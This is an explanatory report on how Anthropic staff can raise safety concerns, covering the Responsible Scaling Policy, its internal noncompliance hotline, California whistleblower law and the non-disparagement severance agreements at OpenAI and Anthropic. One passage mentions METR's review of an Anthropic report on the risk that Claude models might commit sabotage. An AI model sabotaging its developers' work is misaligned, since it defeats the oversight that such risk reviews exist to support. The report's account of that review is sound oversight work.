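# Anthropic's policies and positions on staff who raise safety concerns

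## What an employee can report, to whom, and what can prevent it

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that develops the Claude family of models. It is a Delaware public benefit corporation, which must legally balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October ahead of the company's stock-market listing, states that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

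An Anthropic employee may believe that the company is taking a risk it promised to avoid, or that it describes its precautions inaccurately. What the employee can safely do depends mostly on whether the conduct breaks a law or only a company promise, and on whom the employee tells.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's main promises about catastrophic risk are in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP), first issued in September 2023. The company calls the current version (2026) a "voluntary framework" and uses "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. The policy sets out how Anthropic assesses dangerous abilities in its models, such as helping to make biological weapons, what safeguards it plans, and what it will publish about the remaining risk.

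"Voluntary" means that Anthropic chose to adopt the policy and can change it. The company has a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, for its legal duties. On its Transparency Hub, a web page about its safety practices, Anthropic describes the RSP as its own view of best practice, even where that differs from what regulation requires. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the executive who oversees the policy, propose changes. The board of directors approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect. There have been nine versions, five of them between February and July 2026. The latest is version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, but the policy changes often enough that anyone relying on the exact wording should check for a newer one.

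These revisions can change what counts as a breach. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP, 2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk below acceptable levels. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite in February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. Anthropic (2026) explained that its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that a single company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards. It now also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose targets are public goals rather than hard commitments. An employee who sees the company miss one of those goals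 has therefore not seen a breach of the RSP. But it would be a breach if Anthropic omitted the miss from its next Risk Report, the safety assessment it publishes every three to six months.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, reviewers at the research organisation GovAI took a fairly favourable view of the rewrite. They preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company will not keep, though they worried that competitors would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They also observed that the new documents still rely largely on self-reporting, which is a good reason to care about staff who raise concerns. Anthropic has promised a third-party check of its procedures about once a year and outside review of some Risk Reports, but day to day only employees can compare the published account with what happens.

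Anthropic used to promise its fully unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. Since July 2026 it has promised them to at least 200 employees, and the rest receive a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says some information is sensitive enough that access must be more restricted as the company grows. That is plausible, but the change means fewer people can notice a misleading omission.

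The board of directors oversees Anthropic's management. Two of its members, chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei, also run the company, and Daniela Amodei chairs the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, can elect and remove a majority of the directors. However, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the founders and employees, acting together, can overrule the Trust.

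### Three routes for a concern

An employee can take a concern to someone inside the company, to a public authority or to the public. The obstacles differ.

Anthropic says it has three main internal channels for concerns about AI safety: an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous line for suspected violations of the RSP. The anonymous line has a narrow scope. When Anthropic first published its noncompliance reporting policy, AIWI, a group that works on whistleblowing at AI companies, noted that the policy covers only the RSP and that other policies, not public at the time, deal with breaches of law and other misconduct.

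Employees mainly avoid this route because they fear retaliation, such as being dismissed or denied a promotion for raising a concern. Anonymity is the usual remedy, but it protects them less than it seems to. A reporting tool can withhold a name, but if only five people saw a test result, a report about it must have come from one of them or someone they told. Collecting evidence can also leave traces. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for, among other things, "concerning behavior by insiders". The aim is security, and nothing suggests that Anthropic wants the logs to find people who report. Even so, an employee who has to open unfamiliar files to confirm a suspicion might hesitate.

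A public authority, such as a regulator or a state attorney general, can compel answers that a colleague cannot. But technology workers normally sign agreements to keep company information secret when they join, and the law can override those agreements only for certain disclosures. Even if an employee is free to report, an agency that enforces laws may have nothing to enforce if the company has broken only its own policy.

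Confidentiality duties apply in full to an employee who goes public, whether through a journalist or in their own name, and usually no statute protects the disclosure. Current staff also risk losing their jobs. Leaving first removes that risk, but a company's exit papers may contain a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to say negative things about the company.

### Where whistleblower law stopped

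Whistleblower law forbids employers to punish workers who report wrongdoing, but it mostly covers only reports of conduct that another law already prohibits. California's general statute, as it stood before 2026, had this limit even though it was generous by American standards. Work Lawyers, a guide to California employment law, calls it unusually broad because it covers reports of violations of virtually any law, whereas many federal whistleblower statutes apply only to particular industries or kinds of misconduct.

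Under California Labor Code's *Section 1102.5* (2021), an employer may not adopt or enforce a rule that prevents an employee from giving certain information to a government agency, to a superior, or to a colleague with authority to investigate. Nor may it retaliate against an employee who does so. The employee need not be right, but must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information reveals one of a few things. A notice that CSU Dominguez Hills, a Californian public university, gives its staff lists them in plain words:

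- a violation of a state or federal statute
- a violation of, or noncompliance with, a local, state or federal rule or regulation
- unsafe working conditions or practices, where the matter is employees' own safety or health

A breach of the RSP fits none of these descriptions by itself. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted several lapses. It had finished one round of model evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it attempt a task many times and keeping the best answer. The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. If an employee had disagreed and reported the weak tests to a manager or to the state, Section 1102.5 would probably not have protected the report, because no law required those techniques or set that deadline. The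 same would have applied to a report of something much more serious, such as releasing a model without the safeguards required by the policy, unless a law also required them.

The company responded to the late evaluations by extending the evaluation interval from three months to six in the next version of the RSP, which also shows how a voluntary rule can change.

The law already protected some reports about safety. A company that breaks its safety policy while telling investors or customers that it follows it may be breaking laws against deception, and an employee with reasonable cause to believe so could report the deception with protection. But a worried engineer would have to work out a legal theory before speaking, and would bear the consequences if it was wrong. California legislators later addressed AI workers directly in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and SB 53, which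 he signed in 2025.

Section 1102.5's list of recipients also does not include journalists or the general public. The section does not protect the disclosure of trade secrets, according to a legal summary, Tofigh Law's *Section § 1101*. At an AI developer, that exclusion could cover much of the evidence, since companies treat their training methods and the technical details of their models as proprietary.

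### What departing employees sign

A severance agreement is a contract that a company offers to some departing workers. The worker usually receives money in exchange for waiving legal claims against the company and making promises about future conduct. A worker who declines doesn't get the money but keeps the claims. Any confidentiality promises the worker made earlier still apply either way.

A non-disclosure clause forbids the signer to reveal what they learned in confidence, even if it flatters the company. A non-disparagement clause restricts criticism of the company, even when every fact behind it is public. A former employee who writes that the reasoning in a company's published safety report is poor breaks a non-disparagement clause but no confidentiality duty. If they instead reveal an unpublished test result that makes the company look careful, they break only the non-disclosure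 clause. Criticism that draws on inside knowledge can break both.

The two can also combine into a concealed non-disparagement clause, where the signer promises not to criticise the company and not to reveal that promise. Outsiders then cannot tell whether former staff who say nothing bad about a company are satisfied with it or contractually barred from criticising it.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

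OpenAI used concealed agreements of this kind and backed them with a threat to employees' equity. On 17 May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's departure papers barred former employees from criticising the company for life, and from even acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, according to the passage that the software developer Willison (2024) reproduced on his blog. Vested equity is the stake in the company that an employee has come to own over time, and Business Insider notes that equity often makes up most of technology workers' compensation. A severance offer normally adds to what a worker already has, but OpenAI was threatening to take away pay that people had earned, which a California employment lawyer described to Vox as "egregious and unusual".

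Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. In a statement reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he conceded that the provision existed but said he had not known about it. Within a week, Vox had obtained leaked company documents that provided for the threat and were signed by Altman and other executives, Gizmodo reported. The dispute over what Altman knew was still going in April 2025, when Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher then at Anthropic, accused him in a court declaration of lying to employees about his knowledge of company practices, according to Fortune (2025).

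OpenAI said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure papers and release former employees from existing ones, according to Windows Central. Outsiders had trouble confirming the releases. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post from the following weeks, counted more than 500 former staff who might have signed and only five who had publicly reported their release. It proposed that everyone free to speak should say so, which would make the others' silence more informative. One former employee replied that OpenAI had released him from the ban on criticism but apparently not from the ban on mentioning that ban, so he had asked the company's permission before revealing his release.

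Another commenter, who had signed the agreement, later received legal advice that it was probably unenforceable. She had never thought it covered reasonable, factual criticism, and the risk to her equity had not influenced her. In her experience, people kept quiet more because of confidentiality agreements and the informal ways a company can make life harder for critics or their colleagues. This is one person's account, but her point about confidentiality follows from what the two kinds of agreement cover. Removing a non-disparagement clause lets a former employee criticise what is already public, but most of what an insider could add is not public.

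The scandal led to questions about what other AI companies had asked departing employees to sign. In July 2024, Anthropic acknowledged non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements.

### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic issues the first version of the RSP. |
| 17 May 2024 | Vox reports on OpenAI's exit agreements. |
| July 2024 | Anthropic acknowledges the non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements and says it will drop them. |
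| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047. |
| September 2025 | The governor signs SB 53. |
| December 2025 | Anthropic first publishes its noncompliance reporting policy. |
| 24 February 2026 | Version 3.0 of the RSP takes effect; Anthropic revises the noncompliance reporting policy the same month. |
| 8 July 2026 | Version 3.4 of the RSP takes effect. |

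## Reporting a breach of the RSP inside Anthropic

Anthropic staff can report a suspected breach of the RSP under their own names or anonymously, and the company has promised to investigate. The main weakness is that the Responsible Scaling Officer, who investigates by default, also makes or approves many of the decisions that a report is likely to be about.

### What the RSP promises

The first version of the policy, in September 2023, committed Anthropic to appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer, according to GovAI. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) also commits the company to setting up a process for staff to "anonymously notify the Responsible Scaling Officer of any potential instances of noncompliance". Its changelog shows no change to governance between versions 2.0 and 2.2, so that promise probably dates from version 2.0, in October 2024, or earlier. The channel already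 existed by July 2024, when an employee described it publicly.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), staff can choose who receives their report of a breach. The options must include the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If the report concerns the RSO's own conduct, "at least one recipient will be a member of the Board". Anthropic will "promptly investigate", correct what it confirms, and document both the report and its findings. It will also protect people who report from retaliation. The board gets quarterly updates that cover unconfirmed reports too. If Anthropic confirms a report and finds that it involves a material safety risk, it will notify the board promptly and "may provide public notice". The changelog lists no revision of the reporting promise since *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*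 (2026), in which Anthropic called its governance commitments similar to the earlier ones.

Anthropic decides whether a report is true and whether the risk is material, and it need not tell the public either way. But the quarterly updates include reports that an investigator has dismissed, so a director can ask why they were dismissed. Because the RSP includes protection from retaliation, punishing someone for a report would itself breach the policy.

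Elsewhere in the RSP, Anthropic also relies on staff to speak up. For each Risk Report, it has to determine whether the public version leaves out too much, and it notes that the many employees who see the unredacted text will be able to object.

### The Responsible Scaling Officer

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, was the RSO in July 2024. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the chief science officer, took over that October and still held the post in December 2025, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). The RSP's governance section describes the officer only as a designated member of staff, so an employee should check who holds the post before sending a report.

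Anthropic says the RSO's duties include approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, checking major contracts against the RSP, and making judgement calls about what the policy means. The RSO also receives reports of noncompliance. This can be practical, since the RSO probably knows the policy better than anyone and can fix an honest mistake quickly. But it works badly when the mistake is the RSO's, because an officer who approved a release on one reading of the RSP would then be judging a complaint that the reading was wrong.

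### The procedure since February 2026

Anthropic released a revised noncompliance reporting policy to staff in February 2026 and posted it publicly on 24 March. In its update log, Anthropic describes the revision as adding reporting channels and a way to make informal inquiries, and as bringing the policy into line with version 3.0 of the RSP. The procedure runs as follows:

1. An employee who is unsure whether something is a breach can raise it informally. This does not count as a report.
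2. An employee who decides to report can send an email or use an anonymous hotline run by an outside company.
3. Anthropic's Integrity and Compliance team triages the report.
4. The RSO, or another leader named in the policy, investigates.
5. The board receives quarterly updates, and hears promptly about any confirmed report that involves a material safety risk.

Employees who believe they have suffered retaliation take that complaint to a manager or to human resources (HR).

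In the July 2024 account, the employee could not remember the name of the internal link to the policy, found it by searching, and added some aliases to make it easier to find. At the time, the policy was a two-page document with a link to the outside platform. Anyone could open the link, so staff could report from a personal device or after leaving the company. The platform accepted documents and issued a random password, which let the reporter log in again to add information and exchange messages with the company while staying anonymous. By December 2025, according to AIWI, the platform's provider was NAVEX, a vendor of reporting hotlines.

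### Complaints about the RSO

The biggest differences between the three known versions of the procedure concern who hears a complaint against the RSO.

| | July 2024, as an employee described it | December 2025 policy | February 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary report | RSO | RSO | Integrity and Compliance triages; the RSO or another named leader investigates |
| Complaint about the RSO | Board contact (Daniela Amodei) | President (Daniela Amodei) | A choice of leaders |
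| Anonymous route | Outside platform | Outside platform (NAVEX) | Outside hotline |

The first two versions use different titles for the same person. Some readers of the July 2024 account objected that Daniela Amodei would be an awkward recipient for a complaint involving her brother Dario, the chief executive, and asked for another director. The employee thought either sibling would give a concern a fair hearing, but accepted that some colleagues might be uncomfortable and offered to suggest adding another board member. Anthropic's policy, published seventeen months later, still sent complaints about the RSO to Daniela Amodei. The February 2026 revision was the first to give staff a real choice.

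The RSP guarantees that a complaint about the RSO will go to at least one board member, but the revised reporting policy mentions only a senior leader. The RSP presumably prevails, but an employee who followed only the reporting policy might not know to ask for a board member. Even the RSP's guarantee does not ensure independence from management, because a complaint sent only to Daniela Amodei, who is both president and a board member, would satisfy it.

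### An invented case

Suppose an engineer at Anthropic believes her team skipped a safety assessment the RSP required before a model's release. In a group chat with three colleagues, one of them wrote that the RSO knew and approved the release anyway.

She might begin by asking informally whether the assessment was really mandatory, which is sensible because she may have misread the policy. But her question is not a report, so the promises to investigate, document and update the board may not apply to it. Asking also links her name to the concern. If an anonymous report on the same subject arrives a week later, whoever answered her will probably guess who wrote it.

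If she goes straight to the hotline instead, the outside company can withhold her name, but only four people saw the message about the RSO, so quoting it would narrow the search to them. She could leave it out and report something that many people might have noticed, such as a gap in the unredacted Risk Report, which at least 200 employees can read. That would hide her much better, but it would also remove the accusation against the RSO. The report may then go to the RSO in the ordinary way, which would compromise the independence of the investigation.

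The employee who described the channel in 2024 conceded that if only one person could have written a report, the company could do little beyond promising not to retaliate.

If she does include the message, the Integrity and Compliance team has to notice that it implicates the RSO and keep the report from that office. The team works for Anthropic, so its independence depends on management not interfering. She can then choose another leader, though that person may have taken part in the same release decision. She would do well to cite the RSP and ask for a board member, preferably one who does not also run the company.

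The RSO may reply that the assessment was never required. Since interpreting the RSP is part of the RSO's job, the investigator would have to decide whether this was a reasonable judgement at the time or an excuse made up afterwards. An investigator without technical knowledge may rely heavily on the RSO's explanation.

If the investigator agrees that the team skipped the assessment but considers the added risk small, there is no duty to notify the board promptly. The directors may first learn of the matter in a quarterly update, up to three months later, when the model is already in use.

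Finally, her manager might take her off the project. She could complain of retaliation to that manager or to HR, but either way she would have to reveal that she wrote the report. Since the manager would be the one who removed her, HR would be the only realistic choice, and HR answers to the company's executives.

AIWI cites American securities cases in which 95% of documented retaliation fell on people who had first reported internally. It also notes that about three-quarters of successful whistleblowers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator, had started inside their companies, so most victims of retaliation would be internal reporters even if reporting internally were no riskier. Employers also find it harder to punish someone for a tip they don't know about, such as a confidential one to a regulator. Still, the figures show that internal reporters suffer retaliation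 often enough for the engineer to take legal advice first, as AIWI recommends for serious concerns.

An employee who reported a breach of the RSP internally would be in an uncertain legal position. In its December 2025 policy, Anthropic described raising RSP concerns internally as legally protected from retaliation, and AIWI asked on what legal basis. California's general whistleblower statute would probably not protect a report that a purely voluntary rule was broken, though SB 53 has since added protections for some AI workers. AIWI warns in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that internal policies create enforceable rights only if they do so explicitly and the employment contract does not disclaim them. The employee could therefore have no claim in court even if Anthropic broke its promise not to retaliate.

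### How the policy became public

For more than a year after the July 2024 account, outsiders knew the reporting policy existed but could not read it. In July 2025, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) began a campaign for AI companies to publish such policies. More than 35 people and organisations signed, including former AI company employees, lawyers and academics.

AIWI's open call for the campaign, *AI Companies*, draws partly on interviews with current and former staff at leading AI developers. Many did not know or understand their employers' reporting systems, and some suspected that a report would achieve nothing or make their working lives harder. One said that managers were automatically notified when somebody took training on internal whistleblowing. The accounts are anonymous and come from across the industry, and AIWI does not tie them to Anthropic. AIWI also argued that companies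 lose little by releasing their reporting policies, because the policies contain no trade secrets.

Anthropic staff had already answered a version of this argument. One employee said that publishing a policy matters little compared with following it and expecting staff to use it, and that Anthropic did both. Preparing internal documents for release takes time, and outsiders may seize on a misreading. According to the July 2024 account, employees with a concern would usually just post it in a Slack channel, where colleagues would welcome it.

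Culture does matter, since a company can publish an excellent procedure and quietly sideline everyone who uses it. But outsiders cannot directly observe culture, and the staff most willing to vouch for it are probably those who trust their colleagues enough to post in Slack and have never needed an anonymous hotline. Fear that the policy would be misread also seems a weak reason for secrecy, since the worst likely result was some unfair criticism. One critic had treated the secrecy as evidence of a bad policy but later mostly withdrew that inference, accepting that companies get little credit for publishing good policies. The critic proposed that an outside auditor read the policy and report on it.

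In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic still had no public whistleblowing policy, while OpenAI did. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) reproduces the companies' survey answers. Asked why its policy was private, Anthropic pointed to its Transparency Hub and said it expected to share more soon, which did not really answer the question. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) reports that Anthropic did give details of whom the policy covered, how it protected confidentiality, and its provisions on retaliation and external reports.

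Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy in December. Just before the release, Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported that Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, welcomed Anthropic's decision to act without a scandal or direct pressure from regulators. His praise is a little generous, because California's governor had signed SB 53 that September and Koch's own campaign had been running for five months. Still, Anthropic was only the second major AI company to publish its policy, after OpenAI, which did so following the dispute over its exit agreements.

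AIWI's main criticism was that the policy was narrow and the company's broader policies were still unpublished. An employee may not know at first whether they have found a breach of the RSP or of the law. The skipped assessment in the invented case could be only an RSP breach, but if Anthropic had told customers that the assessment was complete, it might also be unlawful deception. AIWI was also unsure how far the policy covered contractors and outside research partners. The February revision gave staff more ways to report, but it was still about noncompliance with the RSP.

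OpenAI (2026) published a broader policy in January. The 13-page policy treats AI safety concerns as a separate category alongside breaches of law and company rules. OpenAI promises to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. AIWI called the policy the most comprehensive from any leading AI company, but found that it doesn't commit to a separate route for complaints about senior leaders or mention monitoring whether the system works.

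Anthropic's December policy included such monitoring, with "both internal and external reviews", and AIWI considered Anthropic the first leading AI company to publicly commit to this. AIWI then asked for the results, such as the number of reports, the share that were anonymous, and what happened to the people who made them.

### What is known about its use

The only known disclosure about use of the channel came in October 2025 through METR, an organisation that tests AI models and reviews companies' safety claims. While reviewing Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might commit sabotage, METR asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about that report or the documents behind it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records Anthropic's answer that its whistleblowing policies covered the report and that it had received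 no reports of RSP noncompliance relating to sabotage risks or the measures against them.

The question was narrow, and the answer leaves open whether staff had reported anything else. METR does not describe any independent check of the answer. The reviewers wanted to interview staff about Anthropic's other answers, and by publication had spoken to one employee and found no substantial inconsistencies. An absence of reports is also hard to interpret. There may have been nothing to report, staff may have settled their concerns in Slack, or they may not have trusted the hotline. Regular figures on reports would help, particularly alongside anonymous surveys of whether employees know about the channel and would use it.

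The closest thing to a public test of the hotline is still the July 2024 account, whose author clicked through to the empty text box and stopped there to avoid filing a nuisance report. That showed that the link worked, but not what happens to a report after someone sends it. Outside comment in 2026 has mostly been about the company more broadly. For example, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, called its safety culture "relatively strong" but still thought it inadequate.

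In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed four lapses that it had found in its own review. It does not mention any staff report as the source. Besides the late evaluations and the missing test techniques, Anthropic admitted that it had replaced the tasks specified for testing models' autonomy without updating the policy, although an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring an update. In one area, it had also not designed its tests to establish the policy's safety margin, which was meant to allow for a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic thought that the replacement tasks were better and that its methods could not yet measure such a margin with confidence. It concluded that it needed to make the RSP more flexible and track compliance better. If an employee reported similar lapses today and Anthropic again judged the risk minimal, the board would hear of them only in a quarterly update.

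## Speaking publicly after leaving: the severance agreements

Former Anthropic employees can publicly raise safety concerns about the company, whatever severance agreement they signed, as long as Anthropic keeps the promises it has made since July 2024. They have less assurance that they can criticize it on other subjects. The first of those promises resulted from an argument on an internet forum, in which Anthropic was slow to admit how strict some of its old agreements had been.

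### The exchange in July 2024

Around the start of July 2024, about six weeks after Vox's report on OpenAI, Oliver Habryka wrote on LessWrong, the discussion forum he runs, that he was confident Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign concealed non-disparagement agreements. He based this on private information he could not share. He also said the company had offered at least one of them a significant sum to sign. He knew of no threat to vested equity like OpenAI's, but he thought the effect on public discussion was "similarly bad".

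Other forum users tried to test the claim. A current employee said they had reread their contract and found no such terms, but this did not rule out terms in exit papers, which OpenAI's staff had seen only when they left. Someone who left Anthropic in June 2023 said they had neither signed nor been offered such an agreement. Habryka would not estimate how many people had signed, or say whether his source had broken a contract by telling him.

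Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who was then also its Responsible Scaling Officer, responded for the company in a LessWrong comment (*All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*). He acknowledged the practice and wrote that anyone who had signed was free to say so. He regretted that some earlier agreements had been "unclear on this point". His LessWrong account was new and unverified, but Jack Clark, another co-founder, confirmed on X on 4 July that the comment was the company's official position.

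Habryka replied that the remark about unclear agreements looked like "a straightforward lie", because the agreements he knew of plainly forbade signers from mentioning the clause. Neel Nanda, an AI researcher who left Anthropic in 2022, confirmed that his own agreement had been very explicit, though he thought McCandlish might not have known about it.

In a second reply, McCandlish wrote that Anthropic was not claiming it had never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement, and that anyone who had signed one could now say so, even if a non-disclosure clause had previously prevented it. Habryka asked him to confirm plainly that the company had used such agreements, and McCandlish does not appear to have answered.

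The second reply was effectively an admission, and Nanda's account confirms it. McCandlish may well have made an honest mistake in the first reply, but Anthropic had by then spent a month revising these agreements, so somebody at the company must have known what they contained.

### What Anthropic conceded, denied and left open

Anthropic conceded that it had included non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements by default, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. The employment contracts are arguably worse, because they restricted people who still worked there and could not yet know what they might want to criticise. McCandlish wrote that routinely using these terms conflicted with the company's mission, and that the company had been removing them from its standard agreements since 1 June 2024.

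The company denied ever having linked the terms to vested equity. Nanda's account is consistent with that, although he had no equity to lose.

It left open how many people had signed. One forum user asked whether Anthropic had put the agreements to all departing employees or only some, and how it chose which employees. Another asked whether people who resigned had received them too. Companies usually offer severance to people they dismiss or lay off, which may be why the person who left in June 2023 never saw an agreement. At least two people probably signed concealed clauses, since Nanda did not think he was the person Habryka had in mind. The number could be anywhere from two to nearly everyone who took severance before June 2024.

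### Neel Nanda's agreement

Nanda left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months there and received a cash payment for signing the severance agreement. Once Anthropic released him, he published the two relevant clauses.

In the first agreement, each side promised not to make "any disparaging or untrue remark" about the other, or about its directors, officers or employees. Because of the word "or", a disparaging remark could break the promise even if it was true. The agreement made exceptions for reporting a crime to the police or a regulatory breach to a regulator, and for taking part in an investigation. It also exempted protected disclosures under Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996, which shields workers who reveal certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger.

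In the second clause, both sides agreed not to disclose the agreement's terms, its existence or the circumstances that led to the end of Nanda's engagement. He negotiated two further exceptions to this clause and has kept them private.

Under these terms Nanda could have told a regulator that Anthropic was breaking a rule, or praised the company, but he could not safely have published the mild criticism he posted once he was free of them. He worried that Anthropic was too willing to advance AI capabilities and so worsen the race between developers, and he thought it undervalued explaining its position in public. These are opinions about strategy, so the exceptions would probably not have covered them. He also could not have fully answered a friend who asked why he left or whether he was free to criticise the company.

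Nanda is broadly a fan of Anthropic and has recommended that several friends take safety jobs there. He would presumably have given the same advice without the agreement. But because the agreement was secret, a friend who heard this advice while it was in force could not have known that he had promised not to say anything bad about the company.

Anthropic handled the signing better than it drafted the terms. It paid for an independent lawyer to explain the agreement to Nanda and negotiate for him, and would have paid for a lawyer of his own choice. He had some parts changed but did not contest the concealed clause. Even with a good lawyer, it is hard to judge the value of being free to make criticisms you don't yet want to make. In hindsight, Nanda felt he had undervalued his freedom to speak and had not seriously considered refusing to sign.

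### What each form of release allows

In the forum exchange, Anthropic made several offers to past signers. A former policy employee might have signed an agreement like Nanda's in 2023 and now want to publish an article arguing that the company's lobbying contradicts its public statements.

| Anthropic's offer | Who benefits | Effect on her article |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to say one has signed | Everyone who signed | She can tell readers about the clause, but cannot make the criticism |
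| No enforcement against safety concerns | Signers who want to raise safety concerns | Protects her only if the lobbying counts as a safety concern |
| Full release | Nanda, who asked for it, and possibly others | She can publish, within her confidentiality duties |
| Anthropic's own duties continue | Signers of mutual agreements | Limits what Anthropic can say about her, but does not free her |

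The safety exception is the hardest to apply. A former employee could reasonably raise it as a safety concern if Anthropic had lobbied against a law on testing dangerous models, but not if it had lobbied about copyright. Nanda asked whether the company would keep enforcing the agreements for everything except safety. He later reported that he had been fully released, which he saw as a good sign, but he thought it was still unclear where other former staff stood.

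A promise not to enforce a clause also leaves the clause in place, so a former employee would be relying on a forum comment that later managers might read more narrowly. Companies do sometimes enforce such terms. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, the graders wrote that Meta's active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement undermined a reasonable whistleblowing policy.

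A full release would solve the problem, but a former employee would have to ask for it. McCandlish told people with concerns about their agreements to email HR, so Anthropic would learn that she had something to say before she said it publicly. Nanda encouraged others to ask but warned that he could not guarantee the same result.

McCandlish wrote that Anthropic would continue to honour its own obligations under mutual agreements, meaning its promises to former staff. Nanda's agreement was mutual, but the company released him from his own obligations under it.

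Anthropic gave everyone permission to say that they had signed, but a confidentiality clause like Nanda's also covers the circumstances of leaving. If the policy employee quit because of the lobbying, she might still have to leave that out of her article, even though it would be the most persuasive part.

### Were the agreements ordinary?

Some forum users defended Anthropic by saying that such clauses are common. One start-up founder had received two severance templates, one from a leading investor's HR team and one from a leading law firm, and both contained a non-disparagement clause and a clause keeping the agreement confidential. Companies usually include these clauses because they often cannot answer a dismissed employee's public complaints without legal risk, and because they do not want other staff to learn how much severance they paid. The founder added that a departing employee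 could refuse to sign, and would probably give up a few weeks' or months' pay that they had not yet earned.

This probably explains how the clauses got into Anthropic's agreements. The point about declining also distinguishes Anthropic from OpenAI, which had threatened vested equity. But Anthropic asks the public to trust it partly because its staff can hold it to account, and it accepted that the ordinary practice was wrong for a company with its mission.

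The mundane reasons don't require so much secrecy either. A company can keep the payment confidential while letting the signer reveal the promise not to criticise. It can also limit that promise to complaints about the dismissal, so that the signer can still object years later to what the company is doing. The founder imagined that departing employees who cared could have negotiated an exception to the secrecy as a minor point. But a later critic of Anthropic reported, without naming the person, that the company had rejected at least one employee's attempt to push back on a non-disparagement agreement.

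Critics also objected to the timing. Anthropic says it began removing the terms two weeks after the OpenAI story broke, but it told the public only after Habryka's comment. The founder replied that legal changes take time and that far less was at stake than at OpenAI. That is a fair excuse for redrafting templates slowly, but a weak one for leaving past signers under their old terms, since the company could have released them by email. Nanda was still under his agreement when the forum discussion began, and Anthropic released him when he asked. Even so, he did not think the company had acted that badly.

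### The commitment in the RSP

Anthropic has since put a version of these promises into the RSP. The commitment appears in version 2.2, from May 2025, and probably dates from version 2.0, from October 2024, when the company recorded new internal governance measures. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised not to impose non-disparagement obligations on "employees, candidates, or former employees" in a way that could discourage them from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. If it offers an agreement with such a clause, signers will still be free to raise safety concerns and to reveal that the clause exists. The wording is the same in version 3.4, which followed the rewrite of February 2026.

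The RSP commitment rules out concealed non-disparagement clauses for the people it covers. It is firmer than a forum comment because Anthropic can change it only by formally revising the RSP. A severance agreement that broke the commitment would be RSP noncompliance, which staff could report through the anonymous line.

Anthropic can still use non-disparagement clauses if signers are free to disclose them. For example, it could offer a departing policy employee money for a promise not to criticise its lobbying, as long as the employee could disclose the promise. McCandlish wrote in 2024 that the company was removing non-disparagement terms from its standard agreements, but the RSP does not commit it to doing so.

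The commitment may also not cover some people, because Anthropic's list mentions only employees, candidates and former employees, and Nanda's agreement called him a consultant. The commitment does not relax the confidentiality duties that staff accept when they join.

A departing employee should therefore check whether the confidentiality clause covers their reasons for leaving, and read it as carefully as the non-disparagement clause. One forum user planned to ask future employers about their termination agreements before accepting a job, when a candidate has the most bargaining power.

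### Departures in 2026

Several people have left Anthropic and spoken publicly since then. Mrinank Sharma, its head of safeguards, resigned on 9 February 2026 and posted the letter he had shared with colleagues. According to NE Herald's *'World in peril': Anthropic Safeguards head Mrinank Sharma quits* (2026), he warned of danger from AI and from other connected crises. Dylan Scandinaro, a safety researcher, left around the same time to become OpenAI's head of preparedness and wrote of AI's potential for "extreme and even irrecoverable harm", as VKTR reported. These were mostly warnings about AI and the world, which a non-disparagement clause would not normally cover.

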